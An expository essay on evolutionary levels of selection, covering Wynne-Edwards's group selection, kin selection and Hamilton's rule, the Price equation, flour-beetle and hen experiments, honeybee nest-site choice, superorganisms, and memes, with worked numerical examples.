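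Dennett rejected the demand for a mind in 1987, more than twenty years before *What Darwin Got Wrong*. He wrote that selection can "choose" a design for one reason rather than another without representing the reasons, consciously or unconsciously. Sober's toy partly supports him, because it is a mindless process that favours one property over another that always accompanies it. It doesn't support his further claim that we need the intentional stance to understand such a process, because we can predict which balls will reach the bottom by measuring the balls and the holes.

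## Traits said to be for the good of the species

Okasha considered two candidates for agency, the organism and natural selection itself. Many biologists before the 1960s wrote as if the group or species were a third. For example, they explained pecking orders as a way to spare the flock wasteful fighting. They seldom asked how selection could favour a trait that helped the group but harmed the individual that had it. The zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards asked this question, and he developed the idea that traits can exist for the good of the group further than anyone before him.

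### Breeding less to spare the food

In *Animal Dispersion in Relation to Social Behaviour* (1962), Wynne-Edwards argued that animals limit their own breeding so as not to exhaust their food. His argument, as Sinervo explains in *Levels of Selection* (1997), runs roughly as follows:

1. A population that breeds as fast as it can may strip its food supply and die out.
2. A population whose members breed less when numbers are high keeps its food supply.
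3. Restrained populations therefore last longer than unrestrained ones.
4. If restraint is inherited, it becomes common, even though each restrained animal leaves fewer offspring than it could have.

Animals can hold back at the right time only if they can tell how crowded they are. Wynne-Edwards thought they find out from communal displays, such as mass gatherings at a roost. He called these "epideictic displays", from a Greek word for presenting a sample. *The functions of communal displays* (1963) objected that biologists should prefer a term that doesn't commit them to a theory, and suggested that the gatherings divide a species into separate groups. The objection is fair, because calling a gathering a sample of the population assumes what it is for.

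Wynne-Edwards knew that less prudent breeders might take advantage of those that showed restraint. According to Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, a series by the biologist David Sloan Wilson, Wynne-Edwards thought that selection between groups would easily outweigh selection within them. The biologist John Maynard Smith, one of his main critics, said in an interview with Web of Stories that it was Wynne-Edwards's "great merit" to realise that he was making an argument about group selection, in which a trait's frequency changes because some groups leave more descendants than others.

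The ornithologist David Lack had already offered a different explanation of how many eggs birds lay. In 1954 he proposed that selection adjusts that number to the most young the parents can feed. Suppose that 90% of the chicks survive in a brood of four, 70% in a brood of six and 40% in a brood of eight. The parents then raise an average of 3.6, 4.2 and 3.2 young respectively, so a bird that lays six eggs leaves the most offspring. Laying fewer eggs than it could increases the bird's own number of surviving young, and isn't a way of saving food for other birds.

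Much of the evidence fits both accounts. *A Possible Factor in the Evolution*, a paper on clutch size, notes that Wynne-Edwards gave many examples of animals that breed more when their population is sparse and less when it is crowded. Lack would expect this too, because each pair in a crowded population finds less food. An experimenter could test the two accounts by giving extra food to a few pairs in a crowded population. The fed pairs should lay more eggs if birds respond to the food they can bring to the nest, but should still limit their clutches if birds respond to crowding.

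She could also add eggs to some nests. If the parents raise all the extra chicks without harm to themselves, they had been laying fewer eggs than they could raise. But she would have to follow the parents for several years, because a pair that wears itself out on one large brood may not live to raise another. Laying fewer eggs would then be better for the pair, even if the nest could have held more.

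### How unrestrained breeders take over

Suppose that every bird in a population limits its breeding when the population is crowded, and leaves two surviving offspring. A mutant that doesn't limit its breeding leaves three, which inherit its lack of restraint. The ratio of unrestrained to restrained birds then grows by half in each generation. If one bird in a thousand is unrestrained at the start, about half the birds will be after 17 generations. Food may be running out by then, but if hunger kills both kinds at the same rate, the ratio keeps rising because the restrained birds still have fewer young.

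Sinervo makes the point using the term "evolutionarily stable strategy", which comes from Maynard Smith and the theorist George Price. It means a way of behaving that no mutant can invade once nearly everyone has adopted it. Restraint towards unrelated animals isn't such a strategy. It also can't easily get started within a population, because the first restrained bird would leave fewer young than its unrestrained neighbours.

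Selection between groups could still preserve restraint if populations with unrestrained breeders died out quickly enough. Lecture slides from the University of Utah give two reasons to doubt this. Groups often last for many generations, so selection among them is slow, and migration reduces the differences between groups that selection acts on. A single migrant can also bring unrestrained breeding into a population that had been free of it.

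The biologist Gregory Pollock complained in 1989 that the critics had attacked a position Wynne-Edwards never held. They assumed groups with sharp boundaries, but Wynne-Edwards had written about animals that live spread out across a landscape and stay near their birthplace. The blog post *Pollock on Wynne-Edwards* (2012) replies that Maynard Smith said restraint would need isolated groups, not that Wynne-Edwards had assumed them. This seems right, and it means Pollock's point counts against Wynne-Edwards, since nothing in a continuous population stops unrestrained breeders from spreading into the next valley.

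The evolutionary biologist George C. Williams extended this criticism in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966). As Martins and Nomura recount in *Beyond formal equivalence* (2026), he argued that biologists shouldn't explain a trait by selection among groups when selection among individuals could account for it more simply. For example, animals fighting members of their own species usually avoid serious injury, which biologists had often explained as a benefit to the species. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (1973), Maynard Smith and Price used game theory and computer simulations to show that this restraint also benefits the individual.

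Suppose, for simplicity, that winning a mate means two more offspring and a serious injury means ten fewer. If two animals fight until one is badly hurt, each has an even chance of gaining two or losing ten, so each loses four on average. An animal that retreats from such an opponent loses nothing. In a population of all-out fighters, an animal that retreats therefore does best, without any concern for the species.

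*Pollock on Wynne-Edwards* calls Williams's discussion of group selection "a piece of advocacy", and Williams himself described some of his reasons for doubt as *a priori*. Simplicity is a good reason to try an explanation based on individual selection first, but we need a model of the process or measurements from nature to know whether groups differ enough, or die out fast enough, for selection among them to matter.

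### Mice in haystacks

Maynard Smith (1964), in *Group Selection and Kin Selection*, described a model in which mice live only in haystacks. One fertilised female founds each colony, so it starts with four copies of the gene that controls aggression, two from her and two from her mate. Her descendants breed in the haystack for several generations. Then all the mice leave, mate across the whole population, and found new colonies.

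Aggressive mice outbreed docile ones within a haystack, but docile colonies produce more mice in total. Maynard Smith assumed that if any of the four founding genes is aggressive, the docile gene disappears from that haystack before the mice leave, so only colonies that start with four docile genes send out docile mice.

If half the genes are docile, one haystack in sixteen starts with four docile genes. That haystack has to send out as many mice as the other fifteen combined for the docile gene to keep its share. When only one gene in ten is docile, an all-docile haystack has to produce about 1,100 times as many mice as an aggressive one. Even when docility is almost universal, it has to produce more than four times as many. Maynard Smith concluded that aggression would nearly always win.

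Prosocial World objects that the model makes docility as disadvantageous as possible within a mixed group. If docile genes lost half their share in mixed haystacks instead of all of it, the required advantage would fall from fifteen times to eight, and if they lost only a tenth, to 2.4.

In other ways the model favours group selection. *Pollock on Wynne-Edwards* lists the conditions that Maynard Smith thought group selection needed: groups must be isolated for a time, one or a few founders must start them, and a group that outgrows its food must not immediately spread into the territory of its restrained neighbours. The haystacks meet all of these conditions. The model therefore gives good reason to think that group selection needs special circumstances, but not that it is always weak.

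### Hamilton's rule

Maynard Smith preferred an explanation that W. D. Hamilton had just worked out, and he named it kin selection. An animal can spread its genes by helping relatives, because they are likely to carry copies of the same genes. Altruism in the biological sense means behaviour that lowers the actor's own reproductive success and raises another's. According to Hamilton's rule, selection favours it when

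*rb* > *c*

Here *c* is the number of offspring the altruist gives up, *b* is the number the recipient gains, and *r* is their relatedness, which is one-half for full siblings and one-eighth for first cousins. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane joked that he would give up his life for two siblings or eight cousins. Sinervo calculates that losing one life to save two siblings only breaks even (−1 + 2 × 0.5 = 0), and that saving one cousin as well brings the total to +0.125.

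Hamilton's rule leads us to expect animals to treat relatives differently. Sinervo describes an experiment in which David Pfennig raised cannibalistic tiger salamander larvae with full siblings, half-siblings or unrelated larvae. The larvae were least likely to eat full siblings, and far less likely to eat half-siblings than unrelated larvae. We could predict this pattern by assuming that a larva avoids eating its relatives, but not by assuming that it eats whatever is small enough. However, the larvae may recognise their kin by the smell of food they have shared, in which case a larva should also spare a stranger that has eaten the same food.

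Hamilton extended the idea to everything an animal does. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, say that, to a very useful approximation, selection makes organisms look as if they were designed to maximise their inclusive fitness. To calculate inclusive fitness, we start with an animal's own offspring, remove the effects of its particular social surroundings, and add its effects on the offspring of others, weighted by relatedness. If we didn't remove the effects of its surroundings, we would count some offspring twice, once for the parent that received help and once for the relative that gave it.

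Lutz Fromhage and Michael Jennions argue that inclusive fitness leaves out too much of what an animal receives from others. They imagine animals that breed in pairs, where one member has two offspring and the other has to help. If we remove all the effects of help, the breeder scores zero and the helper scores 2*r*, so every animal should want to help, which is absurd. They propose "folk inclusive fitness", which adds back what an animal receives from others. Wild and West reply that Hamilton's definition removes only what is unusual about an animal's surroundings. Every breeder in this example gets help, so the breeder keeps its two offspring, and breeding is better than helping unless *r* is 1. Their reply resolves the example, but it also shows that we have to define the goal carefully before we can use it to predict anything.

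### Altruists in two groups

Altruists can become a smaller share of every group and still become a larger share of the whole population. In a small example, two groups have 100 members each, with 80 altruists in the first and 20 in the second. If *p* is the share of altruists in a group, an altruist leaves 9 + 5*p* offspring and a selfish member leaves 10 + 5*p*. Both types leave more offspring in a group with more altruists, but an altruist always leaves one fewer than a selfish member of the same group.

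| | First group | Second group | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruists at the start | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Offspring per altruist | 13 | 10 | 12.4 |
| Offspring per selfish member | 14 | 11 | 11.6 |
| Altruists' offspring | 1,040 of 1,320 | 200 of 1,080 | 1,240 of 2,400 |
| Altruists in the next generation | 78.8% | 18.5% | 51.7% |

The altruists' share falls in both groups, but the first group has more offspring, and most of them are altruists. George Price found an equation that separates the two effects. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) gives the version for groups, which in words is

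mean fitness × change in the trait's share = covariance between groups + average covariance within groups

Covariance measures how far two quantities vary together. To find it, we multiply each case's distance from the mean on one quantity by its distance on the other, then average the results. The groups' shares of altruists lie 0.3 above and below the overall mean. Their members leave 13.2 and 10.8 offspring on average, 1.2 above and below the mean of 12. The covariance between groups is 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.36. Within each group, altruists leave one fewer offspring than non-altruists, so the covariance is −(0.8 × 0.2) = −0.16. The two covariances sum to 0.20. Dividing by the mean fitness of 12 gives a rise of 0.0167 in the overall share of altruists, from 50% to 51.7%.

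The rise doesn't last if the groups stay apart. With the same rules and no limit on numbers, the altruists' overall share reaches about 59% after eight generations and then falls towards zero, because the first group comes to make up nearly the whole population while the altruists' share of that group keeps shrinking. Altruism lasts only if something brings altruists together again, as small founding groups might.

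Hamilton's rule gives the same result. On average, an altruist in this example lives in a group that is 68% altruists, and a selfish individual lives in one that is 32% altruists. The difference, 0.36, is the statistical relatedness within groups, whether or not the altruists are family. With *c* = 1 and *b* = 5, the rule gives 5 × 0.36 − 1 = 0.8, so altruism should spread. Multiplying 0.8 by the variance of the trait in the whole population, 0.5 × 0.5, gives 0.20 again. If groups of 100 formed at random, relatedness would be only about 0.01, and altruism would decline.

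### Flour beetles and caged hens

In the 1970s Michael Wade kept separate laboratory populations of the flour beetle *Tribolium castaneum* and, every 37 days, used some of them to found the next set. He bred one line from the largest populations and another from the smallest. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* reports that after nine rounds, populations in the first line averaged 178 beetles and those in the second only 20. In control populations, where Wade did not select between groups, numbers fell from over 200 adults to about 50. Selection between groups therefore prevented most of the decline in the first line but didn't make its populations larger than they were at the start.

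Cannibalism helps explain the decline. *Sublethal Exposure to Diatomaceous Earth Increases Net Fecundity of Flour Beetles* notes that flour beetles may eat up to 98% of the eggs they lay, and that this can keep a population well below what its environment could support. A beetle that eats its neighbours' eggs gets a meal and leaves its own young with fewer competitors, while the population shrinks. Wade found that his lines had come to differ in cannibalism rates, fertility, development time and body weight.

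Selection within the control populations reduced the number of beetles, probably in part by favouring those that ate more eggs. Someone who saw only the low final count might wrongly infer that the beetles were limiting their population to spare the flour.

Hens that share a cage often injure and kill one another. Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, used group selection to address this problem. He housed each father's daughters together and kept or rejected the whole family based on its performance. Annual mortality in the shared cages fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth. In a companion paper of the same title, Craig and Muir (1996) compared the selected hens with a commercial strain and unselected birds, in single cages and in cages of twelve. They left the hens' beaks intact, so the birds could seriously injure one another.

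David Sloan Wilson tells a more dramatic version in Prosocial World. He says Muir also bred from the most productive hen in each cage, which produced "a nation of psychopaths" whose egg production collapsed, while selecting whole cages raised production by 160%. Muir's abstract instead describes a comparison with an unselected control line in single-bird cages. The difference matters because Wilson uses the best-hen line to answer people who say the experiment was really about kin selection. He argues that both methods used sisters, so kinship can't explain their opposite results.

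Wilson also says that housing sisters together put aggressive hens in some cages and peaceful hens in others, which increased the variation between cages that selection could act on. A kin-selection theorist would describe the same fact as high relatedness within cages, and the result is valuable to farmers under either description. Craig and Muir themselves wrote that they had selected hens using information about how the hens' kin performed as a group.

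Charles Goodnight, a student of Wade's, reviewed the laboratory experiments in 1997 and concluded that selection between groups had worked in every one, even when selection within groups opposed it. According to the Utah slides, it was also more effective in beetles than the models had predicted. The models assume that a group's character is the sum of its members' genes, but in a real group, small differences can grow as the members affect one another. Wilson and William Swenson saw this when they grew plants in pots that started with soil from the same thoroughly mixed batch. Some pots soon developed mats of algae and others didn't.

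These experiments refute the claim that group selection can't work, but they don't measure how often it works in nature, where no experimenter keeps groups apart and discards the unsuccessful ones on a fixed schedule. Wilson replies that the laboratory groups formed much as wild ones might. Biologists would have to check that for each species, because the outcome depends on how much individuals migrate and how long failing groups survive.

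### Two accounts of one change

Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson led the revival of group selection with *Unto Others* (1998). They accused its critics of an "averaging fallacy". In the example of the two groups, altruists do worse than their neighbours in each group, but across both groups they leave 12.4 offspring on average and selfish members leave 11.6. Someone who looks only at these averages might conclude that altruism spreads because it benefits the individual, and that there is no need to mention groups. Sober and Wilson were right that the averages leave out the altruists' disadvantage within each group, although a critic who also reports what happens inside the groups makes no mistake about the numbers.

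Dawkins (1979) listed "Kin selection is a form of group selection" among twelve common misunderstandings. Wilson holds nearly the opposite view, that everything in kin selection theory can be expressed in terms of selection within and between groups. When Hamilton's rule and the Price equation describe the same change and give the same answer, as they do for the two groups, the dispute is about how to calculate the change, and no further observation of those altruists could show one calculation right and the other wrong.

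Splitting a change into parts with the Price equation doesn't show what caused it. Suppose that long-legged animals leave 12 offspring and short-legged ones leave 10, whatever group they belong to, and that 80% of one group and 20% of another have long legs. The equation gives a between-group term of 0.18 and a within-group term of 0.32, even though group membership has no effect on how many offspring an animal leaves. The group with more long-legged members has more offspring only because long legs help the animals that have them. *From Firms to Computation* stresses that the equation depends only on covariances and involves no assumptions about causes.

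A method called contextual analysis can do better here. It estimates the effect of an animal's own trait alongside the effect of its group's make-up. For the long-legged animals, the group effect is zero. For the altruists, an individual's own altruism reduces its offspring by one, while living in a group made up entirely of altruists, rather than one with none, adds five. Researchers can use this comparison to detect a group effect only if they have included everything else about the groups that affects breeding.

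Martins and Nomura reviewed 94 studies of group selection models. Of the 68 that discussed whether the different approaches are equivalent, 39 said it depends on the case, 14 accepted that the mathematics is equivalent but said the explanations differ, 12 accepted equivalence without that reservation, and three rejected it. One person made all the coding decisions, so the exact counts are uncertain, but few of these studies treat the question as a simple choice between kin selection and group selection.

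They also distinguish two meanings biologists give to selection at several levels. In the first, researchers count individuals and treat groups as surroundings that affect how well those individuals breed, as in the example of the altruists. In the second, researchers count the groups that survive, die out or found new ones. Wynne-Edwards needed the second kind, because he thought restraint spread through the extinction of populations that lacked it. Evidence that helpful neighbours raise an animal's breeding success therefore does little to support his view.

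### What remains a question of fact

Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and Edward O. Wilson reopened the argument with *The Evolution of Eusociality* (*Nature*, 2010), a paper on the origin of insect societies with sterile workers. They argued that inclusive fitness requires restrictive assumptions, for example that the effects of different individuals simply add up, and that ordinary models of natural selection explain the same things without these assumptions. They also argued that close kinship resulted from the evolution of these societies rather than causing it. In a 2011 reply in the same journal, 137 biologists wrote that inclusive fitness is as general as the genetic theory of natural selection and has made many successful predictions, for example about how many sons and daughters animals produce.

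The dispute over the generality of Hamilton's rule depends largely on how we define costs and benefits. If we estimate *b* and *c* statistically from the changes in a population, we can make the rule fit almost any outcome, but we may need to know the outcome first. Wild and West, who defend the rule, note that these quantities may depend on how the rest of the population behaves. If we instead fix *b* and *c* in advance as the effects of a single act, the rule's predictions can more easily turn out wrong, and it can fail when two helpers together achieve much more than twice what one can. The claim about kinship, by contrast, is factual, and biologists can investigate it by working out how closely related the members of early insect societies were.

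House mice provide one of the best candidates for group selection in nature. Some carry a gene variant called the *t*-allele. According to Sinervo, a male with one copy passes it to 85–95% of his sperm instead of the usual half, but a male with two copies is sterile. The variant therefore spreads until many males are infertile. Richard Lewontin argued in 1962 that in small groups, chance sometimes leaves only sterile males, so the group dies out, along with its copies of the variant. This would help explain why the variant is rarer than we would expect from its advantage in sperm.

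Even Williams accepted the mice as a likely case of selection among groups, although other causes may also keep the variant rare. To estimate the extinctions' effect, biologists need to know how small the groups are, how often mice move between them and how often all the males in a group are sterile. They don't need to assume that a group behaves as if it wanted to survive, and a group with only sterile males does nothing to save itself. Selection among groups can therefore change a species without producing a group adaptation, a trait that evolved because it benefits the group.

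## Groups that behave as if they had one goal

A swarm of honeybees looks much more like a group with a goal than a colony of mice does. In spring the queen leaves her old nest with thousands of workers, who cluster on a branch while several hundred scouts search for a hollow tree or other cavity. Hours or days later the swarm flies to one of the sites the scouts have found. No bee directs the search, and the queen doesn't help choose the site.

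### How a swarm chooses a nest

1. Scouts search separately. One that finds a cavity inspects its size, its entrance and several other features.
2. She returns to the cluster and performs a waggle dance, running forward while shaking her body and then circling back to repeat the run. The angle and length of the runs show other bees where the site is.
3. The better the site, the more runs she makes. Other scouts follow a dance, apparently picking one at random, then visit the site and may dance for it too.
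4. Each scout gradually loses interest and stops dancing, however good her site is.
5. Scouts that support one site butt dancers that support another. This is called a stop signal, and a bee that receives several of them gives up her site and becomes uncommitted.
6. When enough scouts have gathered at one site (a quorum), they rouse the rest of the swarm to fly there.

The gradual loss of interest magnifies the effect of differences in quality. Suppose a scout makes 15 fewer runs each time she returns to the cluster. If she starts with 90, she makes 90 + 75 + 60 + 45 + 30 + 15 = 315 before she stops, but if she starts with 30, she makes only 30 + 15 = 45. Starting with three times as many runs leads to seven times as many in total.

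Seeley, Visscher and colleagues (2011) argued in *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms* that stop signals, which bees give by butting each other, prevent ties. According to Discover's *How headbutts and dances give bees a hive mind*, a simulated colony became deadlocked between two sites if its bees didn't butt each other or did so indiscriminately. The model in *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* helps explain why. The number of stop signals depends on how often supporters of different sites meet, so if both sides signal equally readily, they lose the same number of bees. If 60 scouts support one site and 40 another, and each side loses ten, the ratio rises from 1.5 to 1.67. If scouts butted any dancer they met, the same twenty losses would be split in proportion to each side's size, leaving 48 and 32, and the ratio would still be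 1.5.

### Five nest boxes on an island

Seeley and Buhrman (2001) tested how well bee swarms choose nest sites on Appledore Island in Maine, which has hardly any trees and therefore few natural sites. They first tested the preferences of a few swarms. The bees preferred a 40-litre box to a 15-litre box when both had an entrance of 15 square centimetres. When the researchers enlarged the bigger box's entrance to 60 square centimetres, scouts deserted it and the swarm chose the smaller box, in one case within an hour.

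They then gave each of five new swarms one 40-litre box and four 15-litre boxes. The large box stood in a different place each time, and the people counting scouts didn't know where it was. Four of the five swarms chose it. Swarms that chose at random would do this well less than 1% of the time.

A more interesting rival description is the rule "take the first acceptable cavity". In all four successful trials, scouts had found a small box before the large one, about four hours earlier in two of them. The rule therefore predicts only the choice in the failed trial, while the goal "find the best cavity" predicts the other four. If we assume that each description is wrong 10% of the time, with the errors spread evenly over the other four boxes, the five choices are about 47,000 times more probable under the goal than under the rule.

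Five trials are too few to measure the success rate precisely, since four successes out of five are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to over 99%. Seeley and Buhrman also acknowledged that they judged the quality of the boxes by the bees' preferences and did not measure how well colonies survive in each kind. Their results therefore support attributing to a swarm the goal of finding the cavity that bees most prefer, which is probably the one where a colony would do best.

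Their videos show how a swarm can compare boxes even if no single bee does. In one swarm, scouts performed 43 dances for the large box, averaging 37.5 waggle runs each, and 13 dances for the small box, averaging 14.2. In total, the large box got about 1,600 runs and the small box 185. A bee that followed a run at random would be nearly nine times as likely to go to the large box as to the small one, even if it had seen neither.

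### What the goal predicts and what it misses

If a swarm is looking for the best cavity, the order scouts find the sites in shouldn't much affect its choice. If someone spoils the best site, the swarm should choose the next best. Both predictions were correct. Support should also move if the good site moves. In an earlier experiment, Seeley offered a swarm boxes of 5 and 25 litres, and it still chose the larger one after he swapped their volumes.

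In the fourth trial, an observer who knew only the swarm's goal would have predicted the large box, but the swarm chose a small one. Scouts had found the large box, but for some unknown reason few bees danced for any site except that small box, so an observer watching the dances would have predicted the choice correctly. The researchers also removed any bee that danced for a site outside the experiment. The mechanism predicts that the swarm would then ignore such a site even if it were excellent, because no other bee could learn of it from a dance. It also predicts that a swarm may leave for a mediocre cavity just before a scout returns from a better one, if a quorum has already gathered at the mediocre cavity.

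We can therefore predict more from the mechanism than from the goal, but only if we count dances and scouts. To predict from the goal, we just need to know what kinds of cavity bees prefer. These predictions are also much better than those we would get by assuming that the swarm chooses at random or takes the first acceptable cavity, so attributing the goal to the swarm is warranted.

### When a group has adaptations of its own

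A swarm that chooses well benefits the whole colony, but a trait can benefit a group without having evolved for that reason. In George Williams's example, a herd of fast deer may survive better than a herd of slow ones. If each deer is fast because its ancestors outran predators, the herd's better survival is a fortuitous benefit and not a group adaptation.

Gardner and Grafen, in *Capturing the superorganism* (2009), made this distinction mathematical. They described a group as an agent that has a set of possible traits and the goal of leaving as many descendants as it can. They then asked whether gene frequencies change as this goal would lead us to expect. A full match has six parts:

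1. If every group is doing as well as possible, selection changes no gene's frequency.
2. Nor can any rare new variant spread.
3. If all groups fall equally short of the best, selection again changes nothing.
4. But at least one rare variant could now spread.
5. If some groups do better than others, each gene's frequency changes according to its covariance with the groups' success.
6. If selection is changing nothing and no rare variant could spread, every group is doing as well as possible.

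The match depends on selection within groups, which the Price equation separates from selection between them. In the earlier example of altruists in two groups, selection within groups worked against the altruists, so the groups' success alone would have overstated how far altruism spread. Gardner and Grafen found that all six parts hold when the members of each group are genetically identical, since selection then has no differences to act on within a group. Treating an animal as a single agent usually works for the same reason, since its cells descend from one fertilised egg and, apart from new mutations, carry the same genes.

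Four of the six parts hold when group members differ genetically but all have the same expected number of offspring, which Gardner and Grafen call full repression of competition. The fourth and sixth fail because a better group may need a combination of genes that never comes together. Suppose a colony could defend itself better if one member had gene A and another had gene B. If both genes are rare, hardly any colony will have both, so both may fail to spread. When members can differ in both their genes and their expected number of offspring, none of the six parts is guaranteed.

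Gardner and Grafen reserve the word "superorganism" for groups with adaptations of their own. They disagree with David Sloan Wilson and Elliott Sober, who treated a response to selection between groups as enough for group adaptation. Gardner and Grafen's standard is stricter, but because selection within groups is probably never entirely absent in nature, they accept the idea as an approximation where such selection has a negligible effect. Biologists likewise treat animals as agents even though a few genes spread in ways that harm the animal carrying them. A reply, *Group adaptation, formal darwinism and contextual analysis*, distinguishes two ways of understanding the links between selection and optimisation and re-examines when those links hold, so the exact conditions are still open to argument.

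The 2009 model also left out the division between queens and workers. Twyman and Gardner (2026) added it in *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality* and showed that all six parts hold for a colony with one queen and sterile workers. This holds whether the colony's traits depend on the queen's genes, the workers' genes or both. When they depend on the workers' genes, selection on those genes can improve the colony only if the queen is related to the workers, because only she can pass on copies. If workers reproduce or the colony has several queens, all six parts fail. Twyman and Gardner note that colonies where one queen has a complete monopoly on reproduction are rare, and known only in some stingless bees and ants. Honeybees don't strictly qualify, because their workers can lay eggs.

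### Why workers remove each other's eggs

Honeybee workers don't mate, but their unfertilised eggs can develop into males. A worker that lays such eggs competes with her nestmates over whose genes the colony passes on. Whether the other workers gain by stopping her depends on how many males the queen mated with.

Half of a worker's genes come from the queen, and a queen's son has an even chance of carrying a copy of each, so the worker's relatedness to him is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Her relatedness to another worker is 0.75 if they have the same father and 0.25 if they don't. A male bee has only one set of genes and gives all of it to each daughter, which is why full sisters are so closely related. If the queen mated with *n* males that fathered equal shares of the workers, the average relatedness between workers is 0.25 + 0.5/*n*. A worker's son inherits half of her genes, so another worker's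 relatedness to him is half of that:

0.125 + 0.25/*n*

| Males the queen mated with | Relatedness to another worker's son | Relatedness to the queen's son |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.188 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

Honeybee queens usually mate with ten or more males. When a queen mates with more than two, her workers are more closely related to her sons than to each other's sons, so a worker gains by removing other workers' eggs if the colony then raises the queen's sons instead. A worker is even more closely related to her own sons (0.5), so she would still do best to lay eggs herself while preventing everyone else from doing so. But when all the workers remove one another's eggs, few survive, and laying them is hardly worth the effort.

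Francis Ratnieks and Kirk Visscher reported in 1989 that honeybee workers remove eggs laid by other workers and spare far more of the queen's. Visscher estimated in the same year that only about one male in a thousand was a worker's son in colonies with a queen. Gardner and Grafen conclude that this policing represses competition almost completely in honeybees, so we can understand most traits of the colony as serving its success.

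Relatedness may not be the only reason workers remove each other's eggs. If those eggs are less likely to hatch than the queen's, removing them also frees cells for better eggs. The two explanations differ for species whose queens mate once. In these species, relatedness alone gives workers no reason to prefer the queen's sons to other workers' sons, but removing poor eggs would still be useful.

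Gardner and Grafen argue that a colony can have adaptations of its own only after something has suppressed the competition inside it. Policing therefore cannot begin as an adaptation of the colony, but it can evolve because it serves the workers' own genetic interests.

### Herds and shoals

A herd can look as coordinated as a swarm even though each animal is only protecting itself. W. D. Hamilton illustrated this in 1971 with frogs sitting around a pond. A snake comes up at a random place and eats the nearest frog, so each frog's danger zone extends halfway to its neighbour on either side. A frog with 8-metre gaps on both sides has a danger zone 8 metres long. If it jumps into the middle of a 4-metre gap between two other frogs, the zone shrinks to 2 metres.

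The jump doesn't make the frogs safer as a group, because the danger zones still add up to the whole edge of the pond and the snake still eats one frog. But each frog can lower its own risk by squeezing between others, so the frogs bunch together. If a dense crowd were easier for the snake to find, they might keep bunching even as more of them died. We would then predict the wrong behaviour if we assumed that the group wanted to protect its members. Shoals of fish can likewise form and turn together in computer models where each fish only keeps a certain distance from its neighbours and matches their direction.

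### Where the colony's members disagree

Even in a honeybee colony, a goal that predicts one kind of behaviour may fail for another. All the bees in a swarm need a safe nest, whoever their fathers were, so their interests hardly conflict when they choose a cavity. They conflict more over how much of the colony's food should go to raising new queens and how much to raising males. The queen is equally related to her sons and daughters and does best if the colony invests equally in both. If workers leave no sons of their own, they do best when the ratio of investment in females to investment in males matches their relatedness to each:

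(0.25 + 0.5/*n*) ÷ 0.25 = 1 + 2/*n*

When a colony's workers all have the same father, they favour investing three times as much in females as in males. When they have ten fathers among them, the ratio is only 1.2, much closer to the queen's. When the queen and workers disagree, we can't predict the ratio from "The colony wants to leave as many descendants as possible" without knowing who controls the raising of the young. Gardner and Grafen point out that even sterile workers can be party to this conflict, so sterility alone doesn't make a colony a superorganism. Twyman and Gardner warn that this conflict can also make a colony worse at things its members don't disagree about.

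## Memes: whether ideas pursue their own spread

Unlike a bee, a tune or a belief does nothing unless somebody sings it or holds it. Richard Dawkins nevertheless argued in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) that such things evolve. He coined the word "meme" for a unit of culture that people copy from one another, such as a tune, a catchphrase, a clothing fashion or a way of making pots. If people copy some memes more than others, he wrote, a cultural trait may have evolved as it did "simply because it is advantageous to itself", even if it does not benefit the people who have it or their genes.

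Dennett took up the idea in the 1990s and later compared some memes to the liver fluke that makes an ant climb a blade of grass. The psychologist Susan Blackmore went further in *The Meme Machine* (1999). She counted everything that people pass on by imitation as a meme, and asked readers to imagine a world with far more memes than brains to hold them. She thought competition among memes could explain why human brains grew so large.

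The three claimed that when people copy ideas with variation and unequal success, some ideas will come to have features that help them get copied but don't benefit the people who hold them. None of the three claimed that ideas have minds, or thought that all ideas spread this way. In *Back from the Drawing Board*, Dennett (1993) quotes Dawkins's contrast between computer viruses, which spread only because they carry the instruction "Spread me", and scientific ideas, which spread because people test them. Dennett imagined the philosopher Richard Rorty objecting that memes have helped to shape the people who do the testing, so those people may be biased. Dennett agreed that nobody can judge ideas from outside every culture, but thought we can still judge them by the standards we have. Whether or not those standards are good, we can predict from Dawkins's contrast that a scientific idea should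 lose support when experiments go against it, while an idea that spreads like a virus should be largely unaffected.

### The chain letter

A chain letter that circulated in the late twentieth century promised good luck within four days to anyone who sent out twenty copies within 96 hours. It described people who had won money after sending the copies, and others who had lost money or died after breaking the chain. The letter did nothing for its recipients. Charles Bennett, Ming Li and Bin Ma collected 33 versions from 1980 to 1995 and compared the wording to work out the letter's family tree, much as biologists do with DNA.

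Saying that a chain letter "wants to be copied" seems to explain its deadline and threats, but not why it doesn't demand thousands of copies. Hardly anyone would comply with such a demand. Suppose that 20% of recipients comply with a request for 5 copies, 8% with a request for 20, and 0.5% with a request for 100. Each letter then produces an average of 1, 1.6 or 0.5 copies, so the version requesting 20 spreads fastest. David Lack found the same trade-off in birds' clutches. If email makes copying easier and raises compliance with the request for 100 copies to 3%, while the other rates stay the same, that version will produce an average of 3 copies per letter and should take over.

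We need the compliance rates to make either prediction, and once we have them, saying that the letter wants to be copied doesn't help us predict anything more. Attributing goals to Mother Nature had the same weakness. The chain letter is also a doubtful example of a free-floating rationale, because whoever wrote the threats probably knew what they were for. A copying error that happened to make the letter more persuasive would be a better example.

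### What the argument needs

The case for memes with features that serve their own spread runs roughly as follows:

1. Culture consists of units that we can recognise from one person to the next.
2. People get these units by copying them from other people.
3. They copy accurately enough for differences between variants to last through many rounds.
4. Some of these differences affect how often people copy a variant.
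5. So features that promote copying become common, whether or not they benefit anyone.

Critics have often attacked the first premise because it is hard to say where one meme ends and the next begins. Dawkins was willing to count a single phrase of Beethoven's Ninth Symphony as a meme if people remember and repeat it on its own. But none of Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection requires separate units, and selection can act on traits that vary continuously, such as the length of a wolf's legs. A defender of memes can therefore give up the first premise and still say that ideas vary, that people's ideas resemble those of the people they learned from, and that some ideas spread more than others.

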